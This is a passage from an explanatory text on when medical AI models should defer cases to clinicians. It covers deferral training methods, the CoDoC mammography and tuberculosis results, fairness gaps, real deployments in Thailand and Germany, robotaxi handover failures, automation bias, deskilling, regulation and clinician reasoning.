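With a threshold of 80%, the model defers the early pneumonia films, which the radiologist reads less accurately than the model does, and the team makes 122 errors. If the model never deferred, it would make 102. No threshold results in fewer than 102 errors, because any threshold that defers the bedside films also defers the early pneumonia films. A rule that compares the model with the radiologist defers only the bedside films. The team then makes 82 errors, and the radiologist reads 200 films, the same number as with the 80% threshold.

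### How the training works

The error rate L jumps as soon as an answer changes from right to wrong, so developers can't use it directly to adjust a network's weights step by step. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother loss. They add "defer" to the network's outputs as if it were another label, and the softmax step gives it a share like the rest. The loss for one case is

−log s_y − [m = y] × log s_defer,

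where s_y is the share for the correct label and s_defer is the share for deferring. If the doctor got the case right, training raises both shares. If the doctor got it wrong, only the correct label counts, and because the shares add up to 1, the share for deferring tends to fall.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss gives the best deferral rule if the network is flexible enough and has enough data. Suppose a film's most likely label has a 70% chance of being right and the doctor has a 60% chance. At the minimum, the label's share is 0.70/1.60 = 0.44 and the share for deferring is 0.60/1.60 = 0.38, so the network answers. Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing 70% with 60%.

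A simpler alternative is to train the model alone, train a second model to predict when the doctor will be right, and compare the two. With unlimited data and flexibility, this also gives the best rule, but a limited model may use much of its capacity on cases the doctor will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 200 sets of artificial data, very simple models and a simulated expert who was very good on one of two groups. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only when they trained the model to ignore the correct label on every case the expert got right. With the ordinary loss, the two methods were about equally accurate.

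A more realistic test simulated an average person by drawing from labels that real people had given to everyday photographs. The person alone was right 95.2% of the time, the team with separately trained models 95.1%, and the team with jointly trained models 96.3%. Joint training sent 48% of the photographs to the person, compared with about 21% for separate training, so part of the improvement came from more human work.

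Madras and colleagues used simulated people too. In one test, the model predicted from health records whether patients had other serious illnesses, and the "doctor" was a second network with some extra information. The team then reversed 30% of this doctor's answers on men. The models that learned to defer sent more women than men to the doctor, which was correct because the doctor's answers on men had been made less reliable.

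### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial model, and regulators may not allow it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, a deferral rule that works with an unchanged model (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome from each past case, and never uses the image (Dvijotham and Cemgil, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, 2023).

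For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician does better. When the model predicts no cancer, deferring helps if the clinician would find a cancer and does harm if the clinician would raise a false alarm. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the cancers count relative to the false alarms. CoDoC defers at the scores where the benefit is greater than the harm, typically a band in the middle of the range.

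An earlier study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar scheme with two thresholds. CoDoC and a search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results when there were plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better when there were few, because it smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows CoDoC's results at settings chosen to reduce false alarms.

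| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

In the last row, CoDoC did at least as well as double reading with a third of the work. The two specificities work out to about a fifth fewer false alarms. The paper's abstract reports 25%, perhaps from a slightly different setting.

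The row above it needs more caution. The paper describes this version as more accurate than double reading with only 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In its statistical test, the team counted a loss of up to 5 points as "non-inferior", which is a generous margin for cancer screening.

CoDoC also did well in a US test with a second model, from different developers, on 7,074 examinations from New York. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of human readings. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means that CoDoC missed one.

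The first model was less accurate at another US site, where the mammograms came from a population it had not trained on. CoDoC still raised specificity from the radiologists' 88.0% to 91.2% at the same sensitivity. CoDoC had first learned from 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, so the result shows that a deferral rule can adapt to a new site with local data, but not that it would work there without them.

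### Tuberculosis screening with CoDoC

The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The X-rays came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, all of whom had also had a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The team trained CoDoC on half of them. With three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays.

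CoDoC did not help the two most accurate systems. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted it to the test cases themselves, which would be invalid in a normal evaluation. It still barely improved on either system alone. No rule that uses only the score could have done much better on these films, although a rule that also used the image might have.

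The study doesn't measure the value of a radiologist noticing something other than tuberculosis. The team counted "abnormal but not tuberculosis" and "normal" as the same answer, so a radiologist who spotted the woman's tumour would have scored no better than one who missed it. CoDoC learned from those answers, so its training didn't reward deferring a film because a radiologist might find a different disease. The team acknowledges that radiologists may notice diseases that the tuberculosis systems don't classify.

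All these results come from past records. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as theoretical and say the team did none of it in working clinics.

### Newer versions

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add the option of deferring to a person and showing them the model's advice. Their system can also answer by itself or defer without advice. They report that it outperformed ordinary learning to defer, people alone, the model alone and people who always saw the model's advice. They describe their work as the first study of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded decisions, but it learned only from scores, not images.

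Other recent papers question the assumption that a doctor's skill stays the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) deals with experts who get tired, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with experts whose skill changes over time. If a radiologist is right 95% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening, a model that reads a bedside film with 85% accuracy should defer to the radiologist in the morning but not in the evening.

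### What the deferral rule knows about unfamiliar cases

A learned deferral rule is itself a model, trained on the hospital's past cases. If those cases include no tumours, the rule has no data on how well the radiologist recognises one. In Mozannar and Sontag's design, the share for "defer" on the woman's film depends on which training films it resembles. CoDoC uses even less information, so it cannot distinguish a tumour with a score of 0.01 from a healthy chest with the same score.

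The radiologist's skill on unfamiliar cases is also hard to measure, since a hospital has few of them. This matters less when the model has no label for the disease, because even a radiologist who recognised it only 30% of the time would reduce the expected loss from 100 to about 70, plus the loss assigned to the reading itself. The harder problem is finding the film, which the detector has to do.

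The radiologist's skill matters more when a known disease appears in unfamiliar images. If a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 75%, deferral helps only if the radiologist does better than 75% on the same images. The greyer images may have made the radiologist less accurate too. Results from the old scanner can't show whether this happened, so the hospital has to collect readings and confirmed diagnoses from the new one. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC did better than every individual reader in a test with readers it had not learned from, but they were reading ordinary screening mammograms.

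### Gaps between groups of patients

Letting a model answer only when it is confident usually raises its average accuracy, but can lower its accuracy for some patients. In the invented example below, a model checks 1,000 patients for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and the model has learned to look for the tube.

| | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else |
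|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 20 | 780 |
| Unsure and right | 40 | 70 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 60% | 94% |
| Accuracy if it defers when unsure | 40% | 97.5% |

Deferring raises overall accuracy from 91% to 94%, but most of the answers the model still gives for patients with fluid and no tube are wrong. These patients may need the model most, because nobody has treated them yet.

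Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays with the same shortcut. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models answered fewer cases. In a dataset of face photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell steadily. On the X-rays, that group's accuracy rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. In a dataset of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

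To check how unfair the deferrals were, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but deferred without regard to group. On the X-rays, the real model did significantly worse for the worst group at every threshold. They also proved that, under certain conditions on how confidence is distributed, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

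These figures cover only the cases that the models answered, and a doctor might correct the imbalance on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag measured a model and a simulated human as a team in a test on offensive tweets. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-alarm rates. The simulated human's gap was only 0.03. When the more confident of the two decided each case, the gap rose to 0.449, so the team was less fair than the model alone. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap.

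Deferral can also help a group for which the model performs poorly. CoDoC's mammography model had much lower specificity than human readers for women over 70. CoDoC deferred these women's cases more often, although it did not have their ages, and recovered much of the lost specificity.

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that makes the model about equally accurate for every group before it starts deferring. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, whereas their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With these models, deferring improved accuracy for the worst group in all five collections at close to the rate of the imaginary model, though small gaps remained on the X-rays. Madras and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each group. *People-Centred Medical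 Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) combines fairness with deferral in medical imaging.

Using group DRO requires knowing which group each training patient belongs to, and using separate thresholds requires knowing this for each new patient. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but someone may have to look through thousands of films to record which ones show a chest tube.

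## What happens when cases are handed over

The deferral rule gave every deferred film a loss of 4. In a real clinic, the loss depends on who takes the case, what model output they have already seen, and how long the patient waits.

### Refused photographs in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a program that checks the photographs for diabetic retinopathy and can, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the program at 11 Thai clinics.

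The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any picture below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blurs and dark areas that might hide the parts of the eye needed for a definite result.

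A refusal is much better than a silent failure, but here it created difficulties for patients. The clinic told them to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or who couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused picture showed no disease, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the program ran on remote computers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of one day.

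Refusals on this scale could also overwhelm the specialists. Thailand's target was to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If one in five of them got no result and had to see a specialist, each of the 200 specialists would get 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day. The real number could be higher or lower because the reported share is of images, not patients.

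The team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review the refused images with the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The program deferred just as often as before, but a deferral now took a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of a day of the patient's.

A larger trial suggests that the program itself was accurate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with regional specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its specificity was similar to theirs. Even so, 31.5% of the patients needed referral for retinopathy, swelling of the retina, poor eyesight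 or an image the system couldn't grade.

The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a Temple University study in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A program that refuses poor images will therefore tend to refuse most often where there is no eye specialist on site.

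### Two readers for every mammogram in Germany

In German breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A model can defer a case in this system without rerouting it, because the radiologists who would take the case are already reading it.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a program called Vara MG. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 119 radiologists and 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Staff of the company that makes Vara MG co-wrote the paper.

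The program scores each examination and applies two thresholds. It tags the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of them, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares an alert called the safety net. The alert appears only if the radiologist has already judged the examination unsuspicious. It marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The program shows no assessment for the other examinations.

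Eisemann and colleagues compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the program with women for whom neither did. The table gives the results per 1,000 women before and after statistical adjustment.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

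After adjustment, radiologists with the program found 17.6% more cancers than those without it (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and did not recall more women. Before adjustment, the gain in cancers was smaller and recalls were clearly higher, so the main result depends on the adjustment.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the new software, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The team hadn't expected this, so it changed its analysis plan to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and how the program had tagged them. Several checks supported the result, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

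The evidence for the safety net is more direct. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancers that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologists would otherwise have missed. That is about one cancer diagnosis for every eleven alerts. Finding out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers will require two to three years of follow-up.

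### The cancers tagged "normal"

A silent failure could do harm if the AI tagged a woman's examination "normal" when she had cancer. Because radiologists still looked at the images with this tag, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, or about one in 7,700.

However, the radiologists read examinations with the normal tag more quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. This is sensible if the tag is right, but an unfamiliar cancer that the program tags as normal will also get the least attention.

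The control group provides weak evidence that seeing the tag may affect how radiologists read the images. The program tagged those women's examinations too, but the radiologists' software didn't display the tags. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the program considered normal, or about one in 4,300. Chance could just about explain the difference between this rate and the AI group's one in 7,700, and because radiologists chose which software to use, the two sets of examinations may have differed. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which is not what we would expect if they were simply accepting the program's tags.

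Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group. For ordinary screening, this is a strong argument for letting the program clear those women without a human reader.

The argument is much weaker for unfamiliar cases. PRAIM counted breast cancers and split its results by age, breast density and screening round, none of which separates familiar findings from unfamiliar ones. If both the program and the radiologists missed a rare tumour, the woman would count as healthy unless it was found later. The developers also set the thresholds using past data that represented German screening, so the 60% and 1.5% may not hold elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation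 of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without affecting anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to recalibrate the thresholds. If a site skips that step, the model may clear too many women or hand over more cases than the staff can read.

### When every car asks at once

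Driverless cars show most clearly how a handover can fail because too few people are available. Two terms from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, help describe such failures. A car's operational design domain is the conditions its developers designed it to drive in, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. It is the counterpart of a medical device's intended use. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip, such as being parked at the kerb.

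On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out many traffic lights in San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the power cut hit nearly a third of the city. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

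The cars' design did cover dark traffic lights. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes a Waymo statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and the backlog left cars waiting and added to the congestion. Some taxis blocked others. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

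A team that can keep up when cars need help at different times can quickly be overwhelmed when many need it at once. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute. They make 8 requests a minute on average, and if the requests are independent, the number will almost never exceed 20, so a team that can answer 20 a minute will rarely fall behind. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After five minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait ten minutes, probably at a junction.

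Outsiders can't work out how many Waymo cars stalled. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., but this isn't the number that got stuck. At a public meeting in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

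Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software also created the demand for staff by requesting confirmations. Waymo has since begun to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, which should allow them to decide more cases alone. That reduces the queue, but it also removes a human check in the conditions that had led the cars to request one. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission also asked Waymo for its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

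A hospital can run into the same problem with an OOD detector. Suppose a detector normally flags 50 of the day's 1,000 films, and the radiologists have time to review 100. Then a new scanner starts producing half of the films, and the detector flags 90% of those. The radiologists now receive about 475 flagged films a day, and their backlog keeps growing. The detector is working correctly, but the hospital needs a plan for this situation, such as switching the model off and returning to the queue it used before the model.

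### A fallback that made an injury worse

The fallback can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and injured her severely, but she survived.

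Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a car that stays in the lane may cause another one. But it is only safe if nobody is in the way or under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers at the consultancy Exponent found three mistakes behind the decision to move. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position.

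The car therefore chose its fallback using the same picture of its surroundings that had just proved wrong. A remote worker might have seen the problem, but the car acted without waiting for one. During the power cut, Waymo's cars waited for remote workers and blocked the road. Neither stopping nor moving is safe in every situation, so developers have to decide which information a fallback may rely on. A hospital rule that queues deferred films by the model's pneumonia score has a similar flaw, because a score from a model that couldn't interpret the film decides how long the patient waits.

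The aftermath involved a different kind of failed handover, from Cruise to the authorities. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had informed them. In a statement on the findings, Cruise says that its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The review did not find evidence establishing an intent to deceive, but some officials still came away unaware of the dragging, which was the most important fact. A clinician who receives a deferred case with forty pages of records could similarly miss the reason for the deferral.

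### How people respond to wrong advice

A model that answers when it should defer can make the person checking it less accurate through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggested ratings wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

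| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. No patients were at stake in the experiment, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so an attentive radiologist had plenty of reason for suspicion. Radiologists get much less practice at disagreeing with a commercial system that is wrong once in fifty cases.

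The point at which doctors see the AI's output probably matters. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had formed an opinion, which Eisemann and colleagues argue limits automation bias. The "normal" tag was visible beforehand, and they suggest that it may use the same bias to prevent needless recalls. That helps when the tag is right. But for the woman with the tumour, a score of 0.82 for pneumonia at the top of the screen could steer a tired doctor away from the correct diagnosis.

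### What to tell the person who takes the case

If the model defers, the hospital has to decide whether to tell the radiologist that it deferred, and whether to show what the model would have answered. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) varied whether people received each piece of information. Their participants judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, including photographs that an AI system had deferred.

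People did best when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction, probably because the notice prompted them to look carefully, while the prediction drew them towards an answer that was likely to be unreliable. This experiment shows that what appears on the screen can change how accurate people are on deferred cases. Most research on deferral, including the work that used past records to develop CoDoC, assumes that a person is as accurate on these cases as when working alone.

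The participants were not clinicians and the task was simple, so the result may not transfer directly to X-rays. It also doesn't mean that hospitals should always hide the model's advice, since Sun, Strong and Noble got their best results by showing it on only some deferred cases. The best choice may depend on the reason for the deferral. If the model can't distinguish pneumonia from heart failure, telling the radiologist so narrows the search. If a detector has flagged the film as unfamiliar, showing those two diagnoses could mislead, because the right answer may not be on the model's list at all. A plain notice such as "unfamiliar image, no model result" would be safer.

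### Whether doctors keep the skill

Deferral also assumes that doctors will still be good at the work after a model has done much of it for years. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

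In late 2021, four Polish centres started using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but only for some examinations. Researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before this change with those in the three months after it. Doctors detected growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were very experienced.

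The study caused alarm because it was the first to suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors worse at a task that affects patients. But it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled. The centres did 1,382 examinations after AI was introduced, 734 with it and 648 without, and doctors may have found less because they were busier.

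The detection rate with AI switched on also supports this doubt. It was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% the same centres achieved before they had any AI. If lost skill were the only change, one would expect the AI to make up for most of it, since it is designed to find growths. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for specialists who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill, although they could start paying less attention much sooner.

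The finding is therefore a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes it. A similar effect on unfamiliar cases would be harder to detect. A centre can measure its adenoma detection rate every month because adenomas are common, but it would need years to notice that its doctors had become worse at recognising something they see twice a year.

### What the rules require

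The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed legal duties on these points. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from an outside body. This covers most diagnostic software. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use could create risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

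None of these duties applies to diagnostic software yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, the group in which the 2024 Act placed medical devices. An amending law took effect in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 and the date for other high-risk AI to 2 December 2027. Europe's separate medical device law already requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose and warn users about its limitations.

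The US FDA's main guidance on this subject is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations in the labelling, explain how the device fits into clinical work, and plan how to monitor its performance after release. Such guidance isn't binding, unlike federal regulations and the conditions the FDA attaches to particular types of device, such as the requirement that retinal screening programs carry a warning about other diseases.

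These rules would have helped with some of the failures above. A Thai clinic that knew the program's quality threshold could have tested its cameras and lighting before the first patient arrived. But a list of limits helps only if somebody can recognise a case that falls outside those limits, and an unlisted tumour on a sharp chest film gives staff no obvious reason to check the instructions. The AI Act also does not set a maximum waiting time for deferred cases or a minimum number of people to take them, so each hospital has to work out how many deferred cases it can handle on its worst day.

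## How clinicians handle unfamiliar cases

Handing a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor can do something with it that the model can't. Suppose the white patch on the woman's X-ray is a tumour, and the doctor who examines her has seen the model's score of 0.82 for pneumonia. The woman tells the doctor that she has been coughing since the spring and has lost eight kilograms. These symptoms don't fit ordinary pneumonia, so the doctor adds cancer and tuberculosis to the list of possible causes.

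The doctor can now act without knowing the diagnosis. If the patient's oxygen level is low, the doctor treats that first. The doctor may also start antibiotics straight away, because a severe infection can kill within days and a tumour rarely does. A CT scan or a colleague who has seen a similar patch could narrow the list. The doctor can also refer the patient to a lung specialist.

Another option is to repeat the X-ray in six weeks, after telling her which symptoms should bring her back sooner. Doctors call this safety-netting. They often face this kind of uncertainty. The four written cases in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* all involved an uncertain diagnosis and resembled patients whom doctors in British hospitals commonly see.

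Waiting can serve as a test, because the doctor learns much more from a second film than from another look at the first. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 5% chance of a tumour, and that within six weeks 80% of pneumonia patches clear but only 2% of tumours seem to. If the patch is still there, the chance of a tumour is 0.05 × 0.98/(0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%. If the patch has gone, the chance is about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and six weeks is a long time to leave a fast-growing tumour.

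A fixed classifier, whose labels and weights no longer change once training ends, lacks most of these options.

| Doctor's option | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|
| Notice that the case doesn't fit | Only with a separate detector |
| Widen the list of diseases | No, the labels are fixed |
| Order a test | No |
| Wait and compare | No, it scores each film separately |
| Treat the most dangerous possibility first | Only through a lower threshold for diseases on its list |
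| Ask a colleague or refer | Only through a deferral rule |

### Fast recognition and slower analysis

The leading account of how doctors reason is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic recognition from slow, deliberate analysis. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, radiologists diagnose immediately when they recognise a familiar pattern, switch to slow analysis when they don't instantly recognise the abnormality, and move back and forth between the two. Croskerry (2009) describes the slow process as hypothesis testing, in which the doctor proposes a disease, works out what else should be true if the patient has it, and checks. For example, if a patch on a chest scan is pneumonia, it should shrink with treatment.

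*The medical pause* describes three levels at which clinicians handle cases, which are habit, rules and reasoning from knowledge. An experienced emergency doctor who sees ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, gets the team to start chest compressions and defibrillation almost without thinking. A doctor inserting a tube into a large vein follows a list of steps. For atypical and new problems, neither habit nor rules are enough, and the doctor has to reason from knowledge. MYCIN worked only at the level of rules, and the X-ray model has only an equivalent of habit.

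Psychologists still disagree about whether there are two separate systems. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, the most pressing question is how people coordinate them. Low confidence in the fast answer might trigger the slow analysis, or both might run at once while a further process checks for disagreement between them.

If low confidence triggers the analysis, a doctor who is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case will never start it, just as a model that defers only when its confidence is low will answer when it is confidently wrong. If both processes always run, each can check the other, much as the models in an ensemble do, as long as the two don't make the same mistake.

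### Slowing down when needed

Experts handle most tasks automatically, and *Slowing down when you should* (Moulton et al., 2007) argues that much of their expertise lies in judging when a situation requires effortful thinking. An OOD detector has a similar purpose, but an expert who notices the problem can also work on it.

The team then looked for these moments in surgery. In *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), 28 surgeons described two kinds. They planned some before the operation, because a particular step is always risky or because a scan had shown something abnormal in that patient. Others were responses to surprises, such as a tumour stuck to the surrounding tissue. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence influenced whether they slowed down.

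Moulton and Regehr (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, added 147 hours of observation during 29 operations. The ways surgeons slowed down ranged from stopping the procedure altogether to carrying on while attending closely to some small event, which the researchers called fine-tuning. They also described "drifting", the human equivalent of a silent failure, in which a surgeon stayed on automatic when the situation called for more effort. Drifting led to errors and near misses.

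Radiologists do something similar. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* found that radiologists slowed down mostly after something unplanned. The image might contain something unexpected or unlikely, or lack something they expected to see. To react to an absence, a radiologist needs an idea of what should be there, which comes from the patient's story and from anatomy. A distance-based detector only compares the image's features with those of other images.

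Experts in other fields also seem to switch well between intuition and deliberation. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that chess experts moved seamlessly between the two, though the researchers say more work is needed to learn whether this holds elsewhere. A chess player can also see the whole board, while a doctor may not know that a relevant fact is missing.

These studies show that experts do slow down, but interviews and observation can't show how often surgeons should have slowed down and didn't. Attempts to use slowing down as a remedy have been disappointing. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes several trials. In one, trainee doctors who were encouraged to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In another, emergency doctors did no better with more time and no interruptions. In a randomised trial using written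 cases designed to mislead, a slow-down strategy didn't help either.

Moulton and colleagues' theory is about recognising the right moment to slow down, so the trials don't refute it. A general instruction to slow down doesn't identify the cases that need it or supply knowledge that the doctor lacks. But given the trials' results, a hospital can't assume that extra time will prevent errors in difficult cases that a model has deferred.

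### Adaptive expertise

Some experts may be better prepared for unfamiliar cases than others with equally long experience. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984), a paper on cognitive development, distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out known procedures efficiently, while adaptive experts can also work out a new solution when the usual one doesn't fit. Medical educators later adopted this distinction.

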